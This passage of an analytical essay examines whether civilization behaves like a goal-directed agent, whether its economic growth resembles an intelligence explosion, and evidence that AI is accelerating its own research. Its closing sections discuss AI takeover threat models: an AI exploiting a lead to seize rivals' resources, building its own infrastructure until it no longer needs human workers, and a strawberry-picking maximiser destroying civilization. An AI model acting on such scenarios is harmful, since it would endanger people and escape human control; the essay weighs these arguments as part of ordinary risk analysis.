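The measure gives lower scores when the target is easy to hit. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as success in a simulated grid, the score for perfect play went down, because doing well was weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. This is a problem for the claim that civilization aims at higher output. With billions of people trying to earn a living, output could easily rise without anything aiming at the total.

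The score also depends on what we measure and where we look. A river that always takes the lower channel would get the highest score for seeking the sea if we looked only at places where the lower channel leads there. The Jordan also takes the lower channel, but it ends in the Dead Sea, a lake more than 400 metres below sea level. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we might tell real goals from apparent ones by changing the circumstances and seeing which goals still predict the behaviour.

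### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost.

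Their mouse walks on ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and slips to the opposite side otherwise. If it heads right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Suppose the ice changes, so that the mouse slips to the opposite side three times out of four. A mouse that has learned this will head left, away from where the cheese probably is, and still get it 70 per cent of the time. A mouse with a fixed habit of heading right would get it only 30 per cent of the time. On ordinary ice both mice would head right, so we could not have told them apart.

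A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is too cold, making the room colder. But engineers who knew about the change would have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Many of civilization's institutions resemble the thermostat, since any aim they serve may belong to the people who set them up and can still change them.

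Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anybody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A goal can always be specified more precisely, and the same behaviour will often fit several versions of it. They also consider two mice that watch each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations soon become unmanageable, even with two mice.

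We can often tell two particular goals apart by finding a case where they lead to different behaviour, even though we cannot list every possible goal and test them all. For example, to find out whether a mouse wants cheese or just food, we could offer it both cheese and bread.

### Six systems compared

These arguments suggest three tests. Does the system recover after a disturbance? Does it find another way to reach the same result when something blocks its usual method? Does it change its behaviour when the usual method is still available but no longer produces that result?

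| System | Recovers? | Finds another way? | Stops using a method that no longer works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | Yes, it refills its bed after a drought | Partly: it can spill over a dam, but only downhill from there | No, it will flow into a desert and dry up |
| Plant | Yes, a shoot turns upwards again if the pot falls over | Partly: it grows new shoots to replace those it loses | No, it bends towards blue light too weak to feed it |
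| Thermostat | Yes, within the heater's power | No, it can only switch the heater on or off | No |
| Ant colony | Yes, it re-forms a broken trail | Yes, it uses another route | Sometimes |
| Market | Often, as when the price of tin falls after a mine reopens | Yes, as when buyers replace tin with glass | The traders do, but the market has no result of its own to check |
| Chess program | Yes, after an unexpected move | Yes | Yes, if somebody gives it the new rules |

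The ant colony is the hardest case. Ants mark a path to food with scent, and other ants follow it and add more. If the food runs out, ants return with nothing and stop marking the path, so the scent fades. But in a 1989 experiment, Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants a long bridge to some food and added a shorter one later. The ants mostly went on using the long bridge, because it already carried the scent. The colony adapts to some changes without representing a shorter route as a goal.

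The chess program does better because it can try out moves on an internal board. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* separates two kinds of optimisation that people often confuse. *Selection* tries many options, checks how good each one is and keeps the best. *Control* has only one attempt and has to steer as it goes, like a heat-seeking missile. A chess program has to control a real game, where it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by selection among imagined ones. Demski notes that this is the best known way of building a powerful controller.

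Civilization uses selection when firms try out thousands of products and customers buy a few. It can't do this with the atmosphere, because it has only one attempt. A tentative post, *Control vs Selection*, suggests that civilization is best at control, but this is hard to check. As Demski says, to judge a controller we have to decide what would have happened otherwise, and we have no unsteered civilization to compare ours with.

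Goals are easier to test for in an AI agent than in a civilization. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a program whose task was to reach a certain square in a grid. The researchers rearranged the grid without making the task harder, and also looked for information about the goal in the program's internal activity. Nobody can experiment on civilization this way, but wars, shortages and treaties have changed its circumstances often enough to be informative. We can also study its internal workings, because governments and companies write down much of what they are trying to do.

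### Output after wars and depressions

Rising output doesn't quite fit Flint's definition, because it has no end point. He notices the same problem with a person trying to make money, whose bank balance could always be higher. We can avoid this problem by treating a path as the target, such as growth of 2 per cent a year.

Suppose a crisis then cuts output by 10 per cent. If the economy returns to its old path, output ten years after the crisis will be 22 per cent above its pre-crisis level. If it only returns to its old rate of growth, output will be about 10 per cent above that level, and the economy will never make up the loss.

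Some economies have returned to their old paths after large shocks. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American income per person fell by about 30 per cent between 1929 and 1933. By 1950 it was within 5 per cent of where the average growth rate from 1870 to 1929 would have taken it. German income per person fell by nearly two thirds between 1944 and 1946, and passed its wartime peak about ten years later.

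Other economies have not returned to their earlier trend. Cerra and Saxena (2008) found, across a large set of countries, that the losses from financial crises were mostly permanent. Ten years after the 2008 crisis, British output per hour was nearly a fifth below its earlier trend. So it is much safer to claim that economies start growing again than that they catch up.

World output fell in 2009 and again in 2020, and both times it passed its previous peak a year later. These shocks were small compared with Germany's, and Germany recovered partly because other countries still had working factories and could lend it money. If something did as much damage to the whole world, nobody outside could help. Sustained growth is also fairly new, since average income hardly rose in the thousands of years before 1800. Growth qualifies as a tendency of industrial civilization, but nobody knows how large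 a shock it could survive.

It is harder to argue that growth is civilization's goal. Many governments do want growth, and part of each recovery was deliberate. In 2020, for example, they borrowed heavily to keep firms and households solvent. But that year many of them also closed businesses to slow the spread of Covid, knowing this would reduce output. Most said they were trying to save lives. One could say they were protecting later growth, but they would probably have closed restaurants even if economists had told them the closures would never pay for themselves.

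### Energy or output?

Hagens's claim that the world economy seeks energy illustrates Rajcic and Søgaard's problem. For most of the industrial period, output and energy use rose together, so "it seeks energy" and "it seeks output" predicted much the same thing. The predictions differ when people learn to produce more with less energy.

The world used about four times as much energy in 2023 as in 1965, but its output was more than six times as large. Energy use fell by about 4 per cent in 2020 and passed its 2019 level the next year. So rising energy use has been about as reliable a tendency as economic growth, though a slower one.

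Efficiency can even increase total energy use, because it makes energy services cheaper and people then use more of them. Economists call this the *rebound effect*. Fouquet and Pearson (2006) estimated that lighting in Britain was about 1,000 times as efficient in 2000 as in 1800, while each person used about 6,500 times as much light. Each person therefore used about 6.5 times as much energy for lighting. Pueyo expects that extremely efficient firms competing to grow would cause an extreme rebound and severely damage the environment.

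But the rebound is not always so large. The United States used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, although its economy had grown by about 60 per cent. This is partly because Americans import goods that other countries use energy to make, but probably more because cars, boilers and power stations improved and services now make up more of the economy. Most people also have a limit to how much lighting they can use. Pueyo himself accepts that GDP could keep rising without using more energy and materials, for example through online services.

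The oil shortages of the 1970s were a harder test. When oil became expensive, France built enough nuclear power stations to supply most of its electricity, and American car makers roughly doubled the distance that new cars travelled on a gallon. If energy were the aim, we would expect a switch to another source, as in France, but more efficient cars make sense only if the aim was to travel. Rising energy use is therefore a tendency rather than a goal, and it still holds for the world as a whole but no longer for every rich country.

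### Competition and the ozone layer

If Dafoe is right that competition forces societies to adopt whatever gives them an advantage, agreements to give up a useful technology will not last. The clearest counterexample is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, aerosols and foam.

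At first the industrial countries agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists then found that the damage was worse than they had thought and that halving would not be enough. In 1990 governments agreed to stop production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought this forward to 1996. They changed their method when they learned that it would not produce the result.

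They also dealt with a later disturbance. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

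This passes all the tests for a goal. We can also find the outcome written in the treaty, which meets Filan's demand that we look inside. But the agent was a group of governments, and the goal covered only one environmental problem.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country could gain little by continuing to make CFCs while others stopped. Governments therefore did not have to ignore competition to comply, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Agreements without these advantages are more fragile. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. The treaty had held back military competition for more than twenty years, but it failed in those countries when the threat increased.

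So competition does push civilization in a definite direction, and the push can return long after people seem to have stopped it. But it is a tendency with exceptions, which are more likely where people can find a substitute and deter cheating.

### Fewer children

Growth can also mean population growth. If civilization behaved like a bacterial colony, it would turn extra food into more people. Something like this happened for much of history, but it no longer does. The average woman had about five children in the early 1960s and has about 2.2 now. More than half of countries are below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady without migration, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s at a little over 10 billion.

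Birth rates have fallen furthest in some of the richest countries. In South Korea, the number of children per woman fell from 1.13 in 2006 to 0.72 in 2023, even though the government spent more than $200 billion on child care, cash payments and housing help to try to raise it. The government had an outcome in mind and kept trying new ways to reach it, so it had a goal by any of the tests above, but the country moved in the other direction. A goal can therefore exist without the matching tendency, just as the river has a tendency without a goal.

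The claim that civilization tends towards a larger population therefore fails for the present, though the claim about output passes. Someone who expects competition to win in the end could reply that two generations are too few to judge by. The Amish population of North America has doubled roughly every 20 years, from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now, because the Amish have large families and most of their children stay in the community. At that rate, they would number a billion in a little over two centuries. This growth almost certainly won't continue, since they would run out of farmland and more of their children would probably leave, but a small group with large families could eventually reverse a trend that is now nearly worldwide.

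## Whether civilization's growth is an intelligence explosion

World output once took about a thousand years to double, and now doubles roughly every 20 years. Some people see this acceleration as a slow version of the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good expected from machines. In their view, civilization has long used what it knows to learn more, faster and faster.

### Hunting, farming and industry

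In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides two million years of economic history into three *growth modes*, each with its own doubling time. He relies mainly on DeLong's estimates of world output. For most of history these are effectively estimates of population, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence and more output meant more people.

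| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The last doubling time is for the industrial mode alone. Hanson thought the economy was still changing over to it, which is why total output took about 15 years to double when he wrote.

In Hanson's account, new ways of growing appear all the time, but nearly all of them slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the rest of the economy so much that everything starts to grow at the new rate. If this happened again and growth sped up by about as much as it did before, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He admits that this sounds fantastic, but says that a forecast of the earlier changes would have sounded just as fantastic.

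The three modes fit the estimates with an average error of under 2 per cent, but two changes of mode are very few to extrapolate from. The model has also overestimated growth once. Hanson's formula implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year when industry draws level with the older economy, which should have happened around 2020. But according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, which is less than 4 per cent a year.

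*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives a reason why growth should speed up. Any number of people can use an idea at once. If one farmer in a million thinks of a better plough, a population ten times as large will have ten times as many such farmers, and everybody can copy their designs. Better ploughs feed more people, who have more ideas. Kremer assumed that for most of history extra food led to more people rather than higher incomes, and concluded that a population's growth rate should be proportional to its size.

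Kremer tested this on societies that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer expected this order, but these places also differed in their crops and animals, and there are only five of them.

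Naam's example of Intel shows a similar loop inside one company. In the passage Vinding quotes, faster chips let Intel run more detailed simulations, and its design software takes over more of the work from its engineers, who then produce faster chips. But Naam used Intel to argue that such loops need not lead to runaway growth. He noted that growth at Intel and Google had slowed as they got bigger, and said that negative feedback usually limits positive feedback.

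### Why feedback is not enough

A simple equation shows how both can be right. Let y be some measure of what a civilization can do, and suppose that it grows according to

dy/dt = k·y^(1+e)

The growth rate, which is dy/dt divided by y, is then k·y^e. If e is zero, y always grows by the same percentage. As y rises, that percentage rises if e is positive and falls if e is negative. In the table, y starts at 1 and k is 0.02, so growth begins at 2 per cent a year in every column.

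| Year | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 99 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With e = 0, y doubles about every 35 years. With e = 0.5, the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 100 years. Since nothing real can become infinite, something the equation leaves out must slow growth before year 100.

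All three columns have feedback. Even with e = −0.5, the amount that y gains in a year doubles over the century, because a higher y makes further gains easier, though not by enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. Feedback disappears only at e = −1, where y rises in a straight line and reaches 3. So a civilization, or Intel, can use its achievements to achieve more without its growth exploding.

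Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same dividing line for AI. They call progress a *self-sustaining acceleration* when it gets faster without any increase in inputs from outside the loop, which corresponds to e > 0. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. This would happen if e stayed above zero by a fixed amount, but they think e would probably fall, so a self-sustaining acceleration might be only temporary.

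### What the figures show

David Roodman, then an economist at Open Philanthropy, fitted an equation of this kind, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He concluded in a 2020 post that growth has been faster than exponential. In the best fit, e was positive and output reached infinity in about 2047. Roodman did not expect that to happen, but he took it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than economists usually assume. When he added natural resources to the model, output could collapse as well as explode.

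The main evidence is that doubling times have shortened quickly. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post based on DeLong's estimates, says the first doubling after year 0 took 1,000 years. The next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, ending in 1975.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, doubts that the early figures can support such a conclusion. A commenter on his post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, apparently Roodman, largely agrees and says "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may add little to a verbal argument. The commenter also warns that anyone fitting a curve has to specify how chance affects growth from year to year. Otherwise they could claim that any curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, by attributing all the differences to error.

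Whether growth appears to have slowed or sped up can depend on a single early figure. According to Equitable Growth, an American research centre, the world had about 50 million people in 1000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000. Population therefore grew by 0.12 per cent a year in the first millennium and 0.04 per cent in the second. But if there were really 85 million people in AD 1, the rates would be 0.05 and 0.11 per cent, and growth would have sped up. An error of that size is quite possible, because there were hardly any censuses outside the Roman and Chinese empires. We can be fairly sure that growth was faster in 1900 than in the Middle Ages, but not that it rose steadily for ten thousand years, as hyperbolic growth requires. Hanson's growth modes, which involve long periods at a constant growth rate, are therefore hard to rule out.

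The recent figures are much better, and they show the acceleration stopping. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, and the next took 20. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. Hanson cites their forecast as a notorious warning against taking a model too literally. The hyperbola he fitted to his own data went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent.

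Kremer's theory suggests why the acceleration ended. His loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, which stopped happening when richer parents started having fewer children. The population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size until about 1950. It peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 per cent.

Ideas do not seem able to keep growth accelerating without more people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compared the number of researchers in several fields with how fast those fields progressed. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at the same rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The paper estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. Better chips did help Intel's engineers design the next ones, but the difficulty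 of improving chips grew faster than that help, and the industry made up the difference by hiring.

If this is right, e was probably positive for some centuries before 1950, while more ideas led to more people. It has been zero or negative since then, and growth has continued partly because the world keeps training more researchers.

### Does the label fit?

Even for the centuries when growth was accelerating, "intelligence explosion" may be the wrong name. One objection is that output can rise without a matching rise in intelligence. Kuwait's output rose enormously after it began exporting oil in 1946, but Kuwaitis did not become more intelligent at the same rate. Defenders of the term can answer that the oil was already there and became valuable because people learned to drill for it, refine it and build engines that ran on it. For the world as a whole, they can treat rising output as a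 rough measure of a growing ability to achieve goals.

Civilization's growth is a poor measure of cognitive ability. IQ scores did rise in many countries during the twentieth century, by about three points a decade, but psychologists disagree about how much of the rise came from better reasoning and how much from familiarity with the kind of puzzle in the tests. IQ also only ranks people against one another. A score of 130 doesn't mean 30 per cent more intelligence than a score of 100, so we can't tell from the scores whether intelligence was accelerating.

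Another objection is that people and energy explain much of the growth. Since 1820 the world's population has grown about eightfold and income per person about fourteenfold, so output would be eight times as high even if nobody had become any richer. But technology helped produce the extra people and energy. Nitrogen fertiliser, which chemists learned to make from air shortly before the First World War, helps to feed about half of the people alive today. Early steam engines burned coal to pump water out of coal mines, so that miners could dig deeper for more coal. People and energy are therefore part of the feedback loop that drives growth. The growth can still be called an explosion, but "intelligence" describes it less well, because ideas are only one part of a loop that also needs food, fuel and births.

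Good's machines would redesign the part of themselves that does the thinking, whereas civilization has only made the same brains more useful, through schools, telephones and computers. Chollet would call this redesigning the larger system that does the thinking. But these improvements may run out in a way that redesigning brains would not, because a child who can already read cannot gain the benefits of literacy a second time.

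Whether growth over centuries is fast enough to be called an explosion depends on the standard of comparison. Biologists speak of the Cambrian explosion, in which most of the main groups of animals appeared, although it lasted at least ten million years. The last three centuries were also extremely abrupt compared with the hunting economy, which took 224,000 years to double. However, Good's term also suggests a change that leaves people behind before they can react, and the history of growth does not fit that part of his meaning. In most places industrialisation took several generations, which gave people time to pass factory acts, build sewers and open schools, even if they often acted late.

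The remaining objection is that the term becomes useless if it covers all progress. Blacksmiths used hammers to make better hammers, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity could be said to contribute to its own improvement. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), a research group that assesses the risks of advanced AI, describe similar confusion over "recursive self-improvement". Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and some only for improvement without human help. The two authors decided not to use it as a technical term.

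A defender can meet this objection by requiring that e be positive. The label then excludes Intel and probably today's world economy, so it would no longer support the claim that civilization is undergoing an intelligence explosion now. It might still apply to civilization's growth between about 1500 and 1950.

### Straight lines and curves

In his 2017 essay, Chollet went further than these objections, arguing that self-improving systems generally progress roughly linearly because bottlenecks and diminishing returns offset the gains from feedback. His main example was science, which has far more scientists and far better instruments than it used to but, in his judgement, produces important discoveries no faster.

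But progress can look linear in one unit and exponential in another. Each time chess computers doubled in speed, their ratings tended to go up by a similar number of points, so ratings rose roughly linearly over time while speed grew exponentially. The number of transistors on a chip also grew exponentially, doubling about every two years for decades, regardless of how many engineers that took. An explosion in the strict sense depends less on the choice of unit, because if y becomes infinite in year 100, so does its logarithm.

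A post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, suggests that designing machines may have the same diminishing returns as chess. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, a machine a million times as intelligent as the first would improve itself only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent. Each improvement would still help with the next, but intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line. The post argues only that this is possible, and that Good was therefore wrong to say an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

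A system can surpass humans even if its progress later slows. Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to Chollet for MIRI discusses AlphaGo Zero, whose rating rose very steeply at first and then began to level off. Chollet would expect such diminishing returns, but they set in only after the program had passed the best human players. Go is a much narrower problem than designing AI, so the example shows only that this pattern is possible.

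Yudkowsky had examined the question at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which also appears in the book of his debates with Hanson. He thought the answer depended on the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, or how much thinking ability one gains by using thinking ability to improve it. Part of his evidence came from human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but people have been to the Moon. If each further step in intelligence had been enormously harder than the last, natural selection should have stalled long before it produced human intelligence.

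This counts against very steep diminishing returns to better brains. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the brains were improved by natural selection rather than by redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter. He wanted each side to write down its own curve for these returns and say which historical facts would refute it.

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that once an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements, progress would either peter out or take off. Steady growth would need the returns to fall at exactly the right rate (e = 0 in the equation). Hanson expected improvements to come from many firms that bought from and copied one another, so growth would speed up across the economy rather than inside one machine. The last century offers a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's dilemma. Bloom's figures suggest that e is negative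 for ideas, but growth has neither petered out nor taken off, because the number of researchers has kept rising. An AI developer might sustain fairly steady progress in the same way by continuing to buy more computers.

Chollet's view still has defenders. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, because adding more agents and computing power to a problem will produce more repetition and waste.

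### Could the economy explode?

Vinding treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question of whether the economy can. If we suddenly had a million times as many programmers, all of them machines, software would improve until it needed better chips or more electricity than anyone could supply. Somebody would then have to build factories and power stations, which would require steel, copper and planning permission. Further progress would depend on improving the whole economy, a task that people and machines already share. Vinding accepts that growth has sped up sharply in the past, but recent trends in both the economy and computer hardware make him sceptical that it will do so again.

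Thorstad also doubts the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. Predicting one requires assuming that each proportional improvement is at least about as easy as the last, and he thinks this assumption needs an argument. He cites the falling productivity of chip research as evidence against it, along with physical limits on transistor size and on how much heat a chip can give off. He also raises the problem of bottlenecks, which Amdahl's law describes for teams with serial work.

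An example from Cunningham and colleagues shows how severe such a bottleneck can be. Suppose that training an AI system needs two algorithms and that their computing costs add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both algorithms start with an efficiency of 2, overall efficiency is 1. If AI makes the second a hundred times as efficient but can't improve the first, overall efficiency rises only to 1.98, and no further progress on the second could bring it to 2.

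The best response to Thorstad and Vinding is that AI could restore the loop that broke when people began to have fewer children. Companies can use extra output to build more computers, and if computers can do research, more output again means more researchers. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, accepts that growth has been roughly constant since 1900 but finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for workers.

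Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth explodes if two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. The first is that progress in each field of research helps the others, and the second is that higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere made growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation spread fast enough. That is a demanding condition, since a machine that can write software still cannot build a power station. Local opposition also halted at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

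AI could also improve explosively for a while with little effect on economic growth, contrary to Vinding's view. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow capabilities*, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from *broad capabilities*, which raise economic output. The self-improvement loop requires only the narrow ones. AI might become extremely good at writing code, proving theorems and other work that a computer can check, while remaining mediocre at running a hospital. This rapid improvement would still require chips and electricity.

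### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether AI progress had already become self-sustaining when they wrote, in September 2026. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their reasoning goes round the loop like this:

1. Suppose that researchers make AI algorithms 1 per cent more efficient. By past trends, this adds about 0.065 points to a model's score.
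2. The better model makes research more productive. If one full point were worth about 15 per cent more research, 0.065 points would be worth 1 per cent more.
3. One per cent more research eventually makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

At 15 per cent per point, an improvement leads to another of the same size, so this is the threshold. Above it, each improvement leads to a larger one. The actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. At the start of that period, AI's effect on programmers' productivity was not clearly above zero. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate,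 a 1 per cent improvement leads to a further 0.6 per cent, and the improvements keep shrinking until the effect fades. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

The calculation is very rough, as its authors say. They think the engineers' fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the effect of each point has almost certainly been rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The two authors who wrote for METR say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

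The speed of AI progress alone doesn't show whether an intelligence explosion is under way either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number" like the one used for epidemics. Small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above one, and die out if it is below one. A company that doubles its spending on computers may make rapid progress with a number below one. Another company's number may already be above one even though its progress hasn't visibly sped up, just as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases.

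AI developers have started to publish judgements about whether AI is accelerating its own development. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as the plausible cause. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic said the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. At the end of September, Naam (2026) was still sceptical of an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

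The strongest evidence of a change came in November. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. More computing power did not explain the speed-up. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

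Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Anthropic itself told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that a doubling of overall progress would also mean that AI is speeding up research work by much more than a factor of two. Using AI for research does not directly give a company more chips or data, just as physicists at Los Alamos would still have had to wait for the uranium if they had thought twice as fast. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first.

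If METR is right, AI now contributes substantially to its own improvement, and the feedback is much stronger than anything Naam described at Intel. But outsiders must take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public report.

Even a reliable figure of 80 per cent would not show that e is positive. Rodriguez describes a line on a graph that became about twice as steep around October 2025. A single bend could be the start of a curve that keeps getting steeper, or a move to a new constant rate, as in one of Hanson's modes. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but a year of data after one bend can hardly show whether it does.

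So far there is little sign of a similar bend in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

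## What the comparison implies about the danger of AI

People often compare civilization with a superintelligence to make a point about how dangerous AI is, but their conclusions differ. Some argue that AI is no special threat, others that corporations are a worse threat, and others that AI agents will need their own courts and regulators.

### Living with markets

The forum post that measures intelligence by the output of goods and services uses the comparison to reassure its readers:

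1. People fear AI because it may become superintelligent, improve itself exponentially, resist our attempts to align it with what we want, and work in ways that nobody understands.
2. Markets already have all four features.
3. People have lived with markets for centuries.
4. So the four features are not enough to make something a threat to humanity's existence.

The conclusion follows, because one harmless example shows that the features don't guarantee disaster. But few people who worry about AI think they do. They fear that AI might become far more capable than anything we have lived with, and showing that markets are superintelligent in the post's loose sense doesn't rule that out. "Nobody understands it" also means different things in the two cases. The post uses the old example of a pencil, which no single person knows how to make from scratch. But the logger, the graphite miner and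 the lorry driver could each explain their own part if asked, whereas nobody can question the parts of a neural network in this way.

One commenter replied by imagining 15 house cats that live behind walls and can trade only by dropping things down a chute. By the commenter's figures, a cat has about 10 trillion connections between its neurons and a person has about 150 trillion, so the cats together have as many as one person. Trade would help them a little, since one cat could specialise in hunting and another in exploring. But they would never learn abstract mathematics, because offers to trade carry too little information to make 15 brains work as one. People in a market are much better connected, because they can also talk and write. Still, a market can outperform each of its members and be far weaker than a single better mind, and the cats would learn very little about the danger of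 people by studying their own market.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this kind of reassurance "precedented therefore harmless". It is like arguing that we could cope with a supernova because we have coped with hydrogen bombs, which also release energy by fusion. He says that a small lead in AI, unlike a company's lead over its rivals, could quickly become a large one. If the best AI project is two months ahead of the second-best, and its AI thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, the AI can do nearly 17 years of human thinking in those two months. Companies also keep many of their bargains because they will need the other side again, but an AI that could take what its rivals own would not have that reason.

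### Does an AI need a civilization first?

Someone who agrees with Chollet that human intelligence lies mostly in our civilization might be reassured for a different reason. A person alone in a forest threatens nobody, however clever she is. Perhaps a single AI would be equally harmless until it had built its own civilization, and we would notice that happening.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Raising and educating a person takes decades, but a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. They guess that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, which they compare to a small nation. They put little weight on this comparison because they don't expect a copy of an AI to be much like a person. That caution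 seems right, because adding agents often achieved little in the experiments with teams of AIs, and copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge.

They also argue that an AI could use our computers, robots and DNA laboratories to build better ones, until it no longer needed ours. This argument is more persuasive, although chip factories and power stations still depend on human staff. An AI that relied on them would have a reason to keep those people alive and working, but only until machines could replace them.

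### Are corporations the real danger?

In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI that somebody tells to pick strawberries. To pick as many as possible, it destroys civilization and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, thought that Musk had described his own industry. Chiang's argument is roughly this:

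1. The AI in such stories is dangerous because it pursues one goal relentlessly and never asks whether that is a good idea.
2. Corporations already behave like this. The people in charge could stop and ask, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it.
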